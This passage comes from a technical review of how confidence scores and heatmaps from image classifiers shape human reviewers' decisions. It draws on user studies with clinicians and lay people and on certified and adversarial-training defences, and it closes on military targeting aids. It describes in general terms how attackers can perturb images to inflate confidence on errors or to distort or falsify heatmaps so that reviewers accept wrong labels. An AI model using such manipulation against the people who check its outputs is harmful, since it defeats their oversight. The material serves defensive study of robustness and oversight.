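The participants had little chance of noticing the miscalibration, because nobody told them which practice answers were right. Even with that information, ten photographs would be far too few, since reliably telling 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 140 by the usual statistical standards. A reviewer who seldom learns the true answer could use a miscalibrated system for a long time without finding out.

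The scores still changed what people did. Li and colleagues report a disuse rate, the share of the AI's 21 right answers that people didn't switch to, including those they had already given themselves. In the well-calibrated group this rate was 73.0%, so the average person switched to the other 27.0%, correcting 5.7 of their own wrong answers. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points, or 3.6 photographs out of 30, so they must also have given up about 2.1 right answers for the AI's wrong ones. The table applies this calculation to all the groups, assuming that people who changed their answer always changed it to the AI's. The last three rows come from a second experiment, in which the researchers told 126 other people how well calibrated the AI was.

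| AI's scores | Told about calibration | Own errors corrected | Right answers given up | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| Well calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| Too high | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| Too low | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| Too high | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |

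People with the overconfident AI corrected as many of their own errors as people with the well-calibrated one, but they gave up more right answers. Li and colleagues call this misuse. Their misuse rate, which appears to be the share of a person's switches that went to a wrong answer, rose from 28% to 41%. People with the underconfident AI left more of their own errors uncorrected, and the disuse rate rose from 73% to 83%. Both groups were about five points less accurate than people with the well-calibrated AI.

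Agreement and accuracy changed while trust stayed about the same. An operator who only asks reviewers how much they trust the scores wouldn't learn that the scores were misleading them.

The confidence scores in this experiment were off by the same amount on average for right and wrong answers. An attacker can do more harm by raising a classifier's scores only on its errors, as in the attacks that Obadinma and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues didn't try this, but their results suggest that people would then give up even more right answers.

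### Does a warning help?

Before the practice photographs in the second experiment, people read that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each photograph they learned whether their answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described its calibration correctly, but the rest got it wrong despite having been told.

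The warning lowered trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores. In the overconfident group, average trust in the scores was 4.2 with the warning and 4.9 without it, which is reasonable because the scores were too high. But trust in the answers was also lower, at 4.4 instead of 5.2, although the answers were exactly as accurate. People who saw the warning gave up half as many right answers but also corrected fewer of their own errors, so the overall gain in accuracy hardly changed (8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it, not a significant difference).

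Warning people that an AI was underconfident had even less effect. They could have relied on it more than its scores suggested, but they corrected only slightly more of their own errors, and the difference wasn't significant.

Li and colleagues conclude that the warning didn't improve the results of working with the AI. But their measure counts every photograph equally, and a reviewer may care much more about accepting a false label than about missing a chance to correct an error. If giving up a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting an error does good, the overconfident AI's balance is about −5 without the warning and −1 with it. By that standard, the warning helps considerably, but ignoring the AI would be better still, with a balance of 0.

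The researchers could write a precise warning because they had set the confidence scores themselves. An operator facing an attacker doesn't know when the scores are too high, and a permanent warning would also make reviewers disregard correct answers when there is no attack.

There is good evidence that confidence scores can help when nobody is tampering with them. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with an AI model that looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. Physicians were more accurate than the model on X-rays where it had low confidence, and the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. The best results came from having the model read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians. Nobody then has to decide how much weight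 to give a score of 80%, the judgement that people in the city experiments got wrong. But this approach depends on the model's errors having low scores, which a confidence attack prevents.

### Foreseeing a classifier's errors

Heatmaps might help people predict when a classifier will fail. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Each person saw 14 new pictures and predicted whether a convolutional network would recognise the cat or horse in each one. For each prediction, they were shown 12 similar pictures from the training set and how the network had classified them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but not for the new picture. Half of those with heatmaps and half of those without also saw the network's class scores for the examples.

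People with heatmaps got 60.7% of their forecasts right, compared with 55.1% for those without and the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement with heatmaps was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The class scores made no significant difference. The heatmaps didn't change how confident people were in their own forecasts.

People's forecasts were wrong mainly because they overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted that it would be right in 67% of cases, but it was right on six of the 14 pictures (43%). The forecasts were correct 79% of the time when the network was right, 47% when it detected an animal that wasn't there, and 37% when it missed one.

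In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures, 49% and 44%, for how often people foresaw the network's errors. These probably describe only the people who saw heatmaps, because they fit that group's overall result of 60.7%. If so, heatmaps raised the share of errors foreseen from about 37% to 47% and made no difference on the pictures the network got right. That would match the results of Folke and colleagues, whose heatmaps also weakened people's assumption that the classifier sees what they see. This reading is tentative because Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design wasn't suited to comparing the different kinds of outcome.

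Heatmaps also changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network relied on. In the heatmap group, 84% of these were things one can point to in the picture, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the other group, which mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps lead people to neglect causes that have no location. Blur or poor contrast can make a classifier fail, but a heatmap can't mark them because no single group of pixels is responsible. A perturbation spread thinly over the whole picture may be easy to overlook for the same reason.

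### The tasks in which heatmaps help

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found 47 studies that compared people with and without heatmaps. Of these, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't show how large or reliable the effects were, and the review deliberately included small and weak studies. Only about half of all 68 studies in the review reported statistical tests.

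The results depended most on the task people used the heatmap for. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people looked for a bias in the classifier. In two experiments, people with heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they didn't reject the biased one completely. Professional developers also said in interviews that heatmaps helped them see what a model relied on. Heatmaps were useful for teaching too, as people who got them as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart did better in a later test.

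Heatmaps seldom helped people classify pictures themselves, whether the pictures showed everyday objects or similar bird species. They usually didn't help specialists classify medical images either, and they didn't make experts more accurate at finding mines in sonar images. In one medical study, heatmaps made physicians more accurate when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

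According to the review, heatmaps help people who don't know where to look, because they show where something is. A study of experienced chess players fits this explanation. One kind of heatmap helped them choose their moves, while two others, which highlighted too many squares or too few, made them play worse. The explanation also fits the dog pictures in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where people could see the dog but often didn't know the breed.

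The review found surprisingly little evidence that people become suspicious when a heatmap looks wrong. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces just as well with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. In another, sensibly placed heatmaps made people agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong. An attacker who keeps the heatmap plausible may therefore gain some extra agreement, but a distorted heatmap may not hurt the attack much.

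Heatmaps can also make people less responsive to confidence scores. In an experiment described in the review, people who saw heatmaps agreed with the classifier's low-confidence answers more often, and with its high-confidence answers less often, than people who didn't see them. Reviewers usually see the two cues side by side, so a buyer should test them together as well as separately.

### Clinicians and a biased model

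Most of these studies tested lay people, who might lack the knowledge to spot a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

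Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
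| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one. Heatmaps were associated with an improvement of 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This range is consistent with a moderate benefit or a slight harm, but it makes it unlikely that heatmaps would have restored the full 11 points lost with the biased model.

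The problems with these heatmaps should have been easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap marked signs of age such as low bone density, and in the example shown the colours lie outside the lungs, even though pneumonia is a lung disease. Another model associated excess weight with heart failure. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that this model's heatmap highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

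This is close to the best case for heatmaps as a warning sign. Nobody had manipulated the heatmaps, the colours were in plainly irrelevant places, and the reviewers were trained professionals. An adversarial error on a vehicle would rarely be so easy to spot from a heatmap.

According to the medical news site MDedge, accuracy with the biased model fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have (lower specificity). Heatmaps did little to prevent these errors.

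The study was limited by its format, an online survey with written cases, and by its participants, who were younger than average for the profession, with a median age of 34. The participants also make treatment decisions, and clinicians in other roles might understand the heatmaps better. Jabbour blames the difficulty of the explanations, because a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. Training might help, but the experiment didn't test it.

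Even expert reviewers who report low trust in AI advice may follow it when it is wrong. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated AI advice lower than non-experts did, but made errors at similar rates when the advice was wrong.

### Skin lesions and brain scans

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe one reason doctors might misread a heatmap. The colours mark a region without showing why it matters, so the doctor has to supply the reason. A doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the region will assume that the classifier relied on it, although the classifier may have responded to a surgical pen mark beside it. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. They tried to close it with a classifier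 that names the features dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles.

With these explanations, dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than with conventional AI. The researchers don't claim a similar gain in accuracy. If the explanations didn't also help doctors recognise the classifier's errors, their added confidence could make those errors harder to correct.

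A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that dermatologists were more accurate with explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the classifier's label and then with the label and an explanation made up of text and marked regions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they correctly identified melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

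The second round used the same images as the first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them twice. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on one set of test images and 76.9% on another. If the 16 images were more like the first set, dermatologists could also have improved by following the classifier more often. The overall gain doesn't show whether they rejected more of the classifier's errors, which reviewers would need to do during an adversarial attack.

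A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a more direct test of heatmaps, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions.

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

Seeing the prediction significantly improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy. Adding the heatmap raised it by only another 0.8 percentage points, or about seven more correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so practice could also explain some of this gain.

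The same review classed only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy. A survey can't show whether the heatmaps would have improved their diagnoses. In another of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. One kind used altered versions of the image to show what would have changed the classifier's answer. People who saw these reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than those who saw heatmaps, but the participants were not medical experts. Neither result shows how many wrong labels the explanations help people reject.

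### Explanations in words

Fan and colleagues found that a written explanation can be almost as convincing when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Written explanations therefore don't necessarily solve the problem with heatmaps, even though they can give a reason as well as a location.

Alqaraawi and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with similar results. Bussone and colleagues had primary care physicians diagnose balance disorders with the help of a computer system. Those who received a fuller explanation relied on the system too much, accepting its suggestions even though they knew it could be wrong. Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake reviews and highlighted words in the text to explain a program's answers. The highlighting raised people's trust in those answers even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

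## Can the two cues be made reliable under attack?

If reviewers seldom notice that a score or heatmap is misleading, engineers can try to make both harder for attackers to manipulate. One approach is to prove that a cue stays within stated limits as long as the change to the image is below a certain size. Another is to train the classifier so that attacks affect it less. Training doesn't provide that guarantee, but it usually takes less computation when the system is in use, and researchers have tested it against larger changes.

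### A proven range for the confidence score

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, build on a technique called randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one and runs the classifier on all of them. The class that wins most often becomes the label. A small perturbation can change the mixture of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large lead keeps it. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the copies, the label stays the same for every perturbation with a length of up to

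R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Length here means straight-line distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

The average confidence over the noisy copies can't move freely either, and an existing method gives the lowest and highest values it can reach within R. Emde and colleagues turn these ranges into a limit for a whole test set. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence z and correctness c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

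Brier score = (1/N) Σₙ (cₙ − zₙ)²

The labels are certified, so an attacker can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The most harmful remaining attack lowers the confidence score of every right answer to the bottom of its range and raises the score of every wrong answer to the top. An invented test set with four answers shows the calculation.

| Answer | Score | Proven range | Squared gap now | Worst squared gap |
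|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.090 | 0.203 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.640 |

The Brier score is 0.12 without an attack, and no perturbation up to R can push it above 0.25, which is what a program would get by giving every answer a score of 0.5. The proof therefore limits the damage, but it does not rule out an attack that gives the wrong answer 0.80 and all three right answers less than that. An operator who needs errors to score lower than right answers has that guarantee only if the score ranges are narrow enough not to overlap.

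The limit can be computed only on a test set, where the right answers are known. For a new picture, the operator has only the certified label and the range. From these, the operator can infer that if an attacker changed the picture by less than R, the unaltered picture would have received the same label and a score within the range. The classifier might still have been wrong about the unaltered picture.

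The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to limit, because a tiny change in a score can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the worst combination of scores and bins. The search can miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate, and it doesn't prove an upper limit on the error. The table shows their results for the CIFAR-10 pictures whose labels they could certify. The second column converts each length into an equal change to all 3,072 values in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 255.

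| Length of perturbation | Same length as an equal change of | Right answers with a certified label | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, best new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 steps | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.9 steps | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 steps | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 steps | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training in the last column fine-tunes the classifier on the perturbations that harm calibration most. It helps at the larger perturbation sizes, but a worst-case error of 47% means the score could still be nearly meaningless. At that size, the classifier is also certified correct on little more than a third of the pictures. On ImageNet, the new training improved the result by only 1% to 2%.

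Adding more noise narrows the ranges at large sizes and makes the scores worse at small ones. The method is also slow. Emde and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which would take 100 seconds per picture at 1,000 copies per second. That delay may be acceptable for a scan a doctor reads the next day, but hardly for live video.

### Training against attacks on the score

In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's error on each training picture, then updates the network's weights so that it classifies the altered picture correctly. Designers use this method to keep the predicted label correct under attack, so it may not make the confidence score reliable as well.

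Emde and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks under attacks that left every label unchanged. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the calibration error, calculated using bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
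|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| Raise every score | 23.7% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Lower every score | 25.2% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 25.6% |
| Lower the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 23.5% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training cut the worst error from 47.2% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, it made the confidence score less reliable. The adversarially trained network had a larger error with no attack than the standard network had under any of these attacks. Raising every score reduced the error of both adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their scores had been too low.

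Ledda and colleagues offer an explanation for these low scores. Take two classes, and suppose that pictures exactly like the one on screen show a tank with probability z, where z is above one half. Given enough data, standard training settles on a score of z. If an attacker can shift the score by β, adversarial training settles on

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.82. An attacker who wants a very high score must then raise it further, and one who wants a very low score must bring the picture close to the decision boundary, which the training makes difficult. However, answers scored 0.82 are right 90% of the time, so an operator who kept a review threshold of 0.9 would send many correct answers to a human. Temperature scaling with a T below 1 could raise the scores again, but it would also magnify whatever an attacker adds to the gap between the logits.

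Obadinma and colleagues, whose attacks are described earlier, also proposed two defences designed specifically for the confidence score. One trains the model on their most damaging confidence attack, and the other moves low scores into a higher range after training.

### Flattening the bends

In the earlier toy case, f = max(a, b), the function's sharp corner let a change of 0.01 to each input move the whole highlight from the tracks to the turret. A smoother function avoids the jump:

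f = (1/β) log(exp(βa) + exp(βb))

Here β sets the sharpness of the corner, and the turret's share of the gradient is 1 / (1 + exp(β(b − a))). With β = 1,000, the function is almost the same as the maximum, and the turret's share jumps from practically 0 to practically 1. With β = 10, the same change moves the share only from 47.5% to 52.5%. This smoothing also raises the output from 1.01 to 1.07.

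*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a general limit for a network with a single unit, f = H(w·x). If the picture changes from x to x′, the length of the change in the gradient map is at most

max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply H bends. Halving the sharpest bend halves the most that an attacker can do with a perturbation of a given length. In a deep network the bends of many units combine, so this formula explains the aim of the defence without giving a usable guarantee.

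Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the corner in the ReLU function, and others have tried penalties and special training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several of these methods on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they treated the heatmap as a vector and searched for the small perturbation that turned it furthest while hardly changing the outputs. Their sensitivity measure is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and about 1.4 if it turns by 90 degrees.

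| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Rounded ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Rounded ReLU put in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
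| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, the best practical methods reduced average turning from about 35 degrees to about 6. The gradient penalty made training about four times as slow, while the higher learning rate, which Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend, added almost no overhead. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and large steps tend to move a network away from solutions that are very sensitive to small weight changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, moving away from these solutions also reduces bending with respect to the pixels.

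These figures are averages with a wide spread, and they come from networks trained from scratch on small image datasets. The search also doesn't prove a limit on how much the heatmaps can change, because a stronger attack might change them more.

The remedy may also fail for attention maps, which many developers use to explain vision transformers. These maps show the network's attention weights, which record how much each part of the picture draws on each other part. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that methods that steady gradient maps often don't steady attention maps, and that a higher learning rate can make attention maps easier to manipulate. They trace this to the softmax function in the attention mechanism. Replacing it restored the benefit in their tests, but a developer who does this can't reuse an existing model's weights.

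### Certifying a heatmap pixel by pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof for heatmaps that works with any heatmap method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a percentage K, and reduce each heatmap to two values, 1 for the K% of pixels with the most credit and 0 for the rest.
2. Make 100 copies of the picture with random noise (σ = 0.15), and compute the reduced heatmap of each copy.
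3. For each pixel, count how many copies gave it a 1 and how many a 0.
4. Certify the more common value if its true share is above τ = 0.75, with a statistical error rate of 0.001. Otherwise leave the pixel grey.

The guarantee holds for perturbations of length up to σ Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. Within that limit, a pixel certified as important or unimportant stays that way. Raising τ to 0.9 would extend the limit to 0.19 but certify fewer pixels. Using more noise would also extend it but make the maps less stable.

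A length of 0.10 is very small for a photograph. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so a change of that length spread equally across them would alter each by at most 0.07 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The black-box confidence attack by Galil and El-Yaniv allowed each value to change by up to 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, which can add up to a length of 1.9, nineteen times the proven limit.

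Anani and colleagues tested 12 heatmap methods on five networks. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels, so a reviewer would see a nearly all-grey map. Two methods did much better: LRP, the layer-by-layer method that Heo and colleagues tested, and RISE, which covers random parts of the picture many times and averages the results. Coarse maps from the network's last layers, such as Grad-CAM, were also more stable than maps computed at the pixels.

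The certified map is a new map built from votes on noisy pictures, and it may leave out detail that the original heatmap showed. Making one also takes 100 heatmaps, which is a lot of computation for RISE, since each of its maps already requires many runs of the classifier. Two of the networks had classified the test pictures with high confidence, so the experiment doesn't show what certified maps look like when the classifier is wrong.

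### A stable heatmap can still mislead

Stability is easy to achieve if a heatmap carries little information about the image. In the table from Mehrpanah and colleagues, the ResNet-50 with perfectly stable heatmaps was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. Anani and colleagues saw something similar with plain gradients and guided backpropagation in ResNet-18's last layer. These maps were among the most certifiable because they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image.

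To check whether certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues put four pictures of different classes into one square and asked for a heatmap of one class. A good map should highlight that class's quarter. The grid-like maps did no better than chance, yet they did well on the common faithfulness test of deleting the highlighted pixels. Anani and colleagues think this is because deleting pixels in a grid damages the whole picture, which lowers the score wherever the evidence is. A buyer therefore can't rule out a useless map with a stability figure and a deletion test alone.

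Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, agree that highlights can hold steady under attack and still mark the wrong part of the picture. They therefore train the network to keep its Grad-CAM map steady under attack and to match that map to a reference map of where the evidence should be. Accuracy under attack rose sharply. On one set of photographs, for example, it reached 56%, compared with at most 7% for the other methods tested. Training took 16% longer. The main comparison leaves out standard adversarial training, though, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from guiding the heatmap.

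The weak point is the reference map. Drawing one by hand for every training picture takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the picture, arguing that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects. But if the picture shows a dark tank under a bright sky, the reference would direct the network to the sky.

The faithfulness results are mixed. On wildlife photographs from one camera site, deleting the highlighted region lowered the correct class's score by 86 points, compared with 55 for ordinary training, so the network did depend on that region. But keeping only the highlighted region still lowered the score by 51 points, compared with 26 for ordinary training, which means that much of what the network needed lay outside it.

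People may not notice such gaps when a heatmap looks tidy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students saw gradient maps for 20 pictures, half small photographs from CIFAR-10 and half pictures of clothing. Each picture came with three maps, from a normally trained network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one that also blurred its internal feature maps. The students didn't know which network had produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

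| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness of gradient maps, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.24 |

Average trust rose by more than a point, but faithfulness (how fast accuracy falls when the tester removes highlighted pixels) improved only a little. On the clothing pictures it barely changed (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23). The students also put more trust in networks that made about twice as many errors on unaltered photographs. They saw only the maps, so they could not have known this, and under attack the extra trust would have been deserved. But their comments were about how the maps looked, calling the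 normal network's too noisy and praising the blurred network's for clarity.

The students weren't asked to find wrong labels. This evidence suggests that if a supplier retrains a classifier to produce neater heatmaps, reviewers will trust it more, even if they don't get better at catching its errors.

The stability measures need the same caution, because the study tested how well the maps kept their structure under random noise, and a map that withstands noise may still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of the change. By another measure, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits, adversarial training made gradient maps slightly less stable on all three sets of pictures, and blurring recovered part of the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues, who did search for the worst perturbation, found that adversarial training helped. The two papers also report different effects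 on accuracy on Imagenette. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% when the network trained only on altered pictures, but didn't fall when altered pictures were added to ordinary training.

A stable heatmap can even make errors harder to catch. If a perturbation smaller than the proven limit changes the label from "tank" to "truck", the certified pixels cannot change, so the reviewer sees the same map beside the wrong label as beside the right one. Without the certificate, an attacker would need a joint attack on the label and the heatmap to achieve that. A certified heatmap is therefore safer when the label is also certified against perturbations at least as large.

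### Testing whether label and explanation agree

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) uses a program instead of a person to check whether the label fits the features that the network detects. Each pair of classes has one concept, defined as whatever those two classes share and the others lack. Ten classes therefore give 45 concepts, nine for each class. An extra layer on top of an existing network learns to detect them. If the network labels a picture "dog", the program gives a warning unless this layer reports all nine dog concepts and none of the other 36. The concepts don't need names, and a person might not recognise them.

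The table shows how often answers pass this check. The figures for correct answers follow from the accuracies Nanda and colleagues report for pictures that pass and fail. PGD is a strong iterative attack, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

| Pictures | Right answers that pass | PGD errors that pass | DeepFool errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1% | 59% |
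| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 75% | 0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92% | 50% | 55% |

Passing the check on CIFAR-10 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 95 if the attacker uses PGD, but only by 1.6 if the attacker uses DeepFool. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio from the first section. With 100 classes, it is below 2 for both attacks. On the clothing pictures, the check missed almost nothing but rejected a quarter of the right answers. A score threshold might catch some DeepFool errors, which tend to lie just past the decision boundary.

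An attacker who knows about the check has to change the label and all the matching concepts together. On CIFAR-10, this took perturbations with an average length of 5.31, compared with 0.31 for changing the label alone. Nanda and colleagues also tried a check based on calibrated confidence scores. On ordinary pictures, it separated right from wrong answers about as well as the concept check did, but an attacker could pass it with a perturbation almost ten times smaller.

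They then asked online workers whether pictures contained an adversarial perturbation. The workers recognised 49.8% of the pictures altered to change only the label, about what guessing would give, and 85% of those altered to make the concepts match the label as well. So to pass the check, an attacker has to leave traces that people can see. This makes human reviewers useful again, because they can look for those traces without knowing dog breeds or vehicle types.

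Nanda and colleagues don't report, alongside these two figures, how often workers suspected unaltered pictures, and the 85% means less if workers suspected many of those too. Workers who know they are looking for alterations will also find more of them than a reviewer who is thinking about the label. The changes had an average length of 5.31 and a standard deviation of 5.62, so some pictures must have needed far smaller changes, and an attacker who can choose among many pictures would use those. Nanda and colleagues used only one adapted attack, on small networks, and they say their method has no theoretical guarantees.

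### Changes outside the proofs

The certificates for scores and heatmaps cover only perturbations up to a stated straight-line length, which excludes most adversarial patches. The patch that Subramanya and colleagues hid from Grad-CAM covered 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. If it changed each value by 0.3 on average, its length would be at least 33, more than 300 times the limit of 0.10 for certified heatmaps. No realistic amount of noise could raise the limit that far, because the classifier would no longer recognise anything in the noisy copies.

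Even harmless physical changes are usually too large for the proofs to cover as well. If the sun comes out and raises every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 0.05, the picture moves a distance of 19. Turning the camera slightly can move it further, because the edges of objects fall on different pixels. Paint, netting or a printed sheet on a vehicle would change the picture in both ways at once. A supplier who calls a score or heatmap certified should state the proven distance in steps of pixel brightness, and the share of the buyer's own pictures and pixels that reach it.

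The proofs also apply to whatever model is used, even one that someone has tampered with. If a network has been altered to produce false heatmaps, as Heo and colleagues did, those heatmaps can still pass certification, because the procedure only checks that a heatmap stays the same when the picture changes slightly. For example, a heatmap that always highlights the border of the picture would pass easily.

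## Do explainable targeting aids help or mislead military reviewers?

Armies paint their vehicles, cover them with nets and set out decoys, so software that looks for military targets has to deal with deliberately altered scenes even when nobody attacks the software itself. These changes are far too large for the certified guarantees in the previous section to cover. Military reviewers may have years of training, which most participants in the civilian experiments lacked, but they may also have much less time. None of the military experiments discussed below used heatmaps or adversarial inputs. A test of trained operators with both may exist, perhaps in classified work, but for now much of the answer has to be inferred from civilian tasks.

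### What the displays show

A targeting aid searches images or other sensor data for possible targets and presents them to a person. The simplest display is a box, which shows an object's position and implies a label but gives no confidence score or reason for the detection. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes aids for mine hunting at sea that highlight objects on a sonar image for an operator to examine.

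Some experimental displays show how likely each possible identity of a target is. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* compared two ways of showing these probabilities on a tactical map. One printed them on a label beside the target, and the other showed them only when the user moved the pointer over a dot. Users understood the situation best with the permanent labels, because nobody could overlook them. The sample was small, and the trial tested how well people took in the displayed information, which helps them only if the probabilities are correct.

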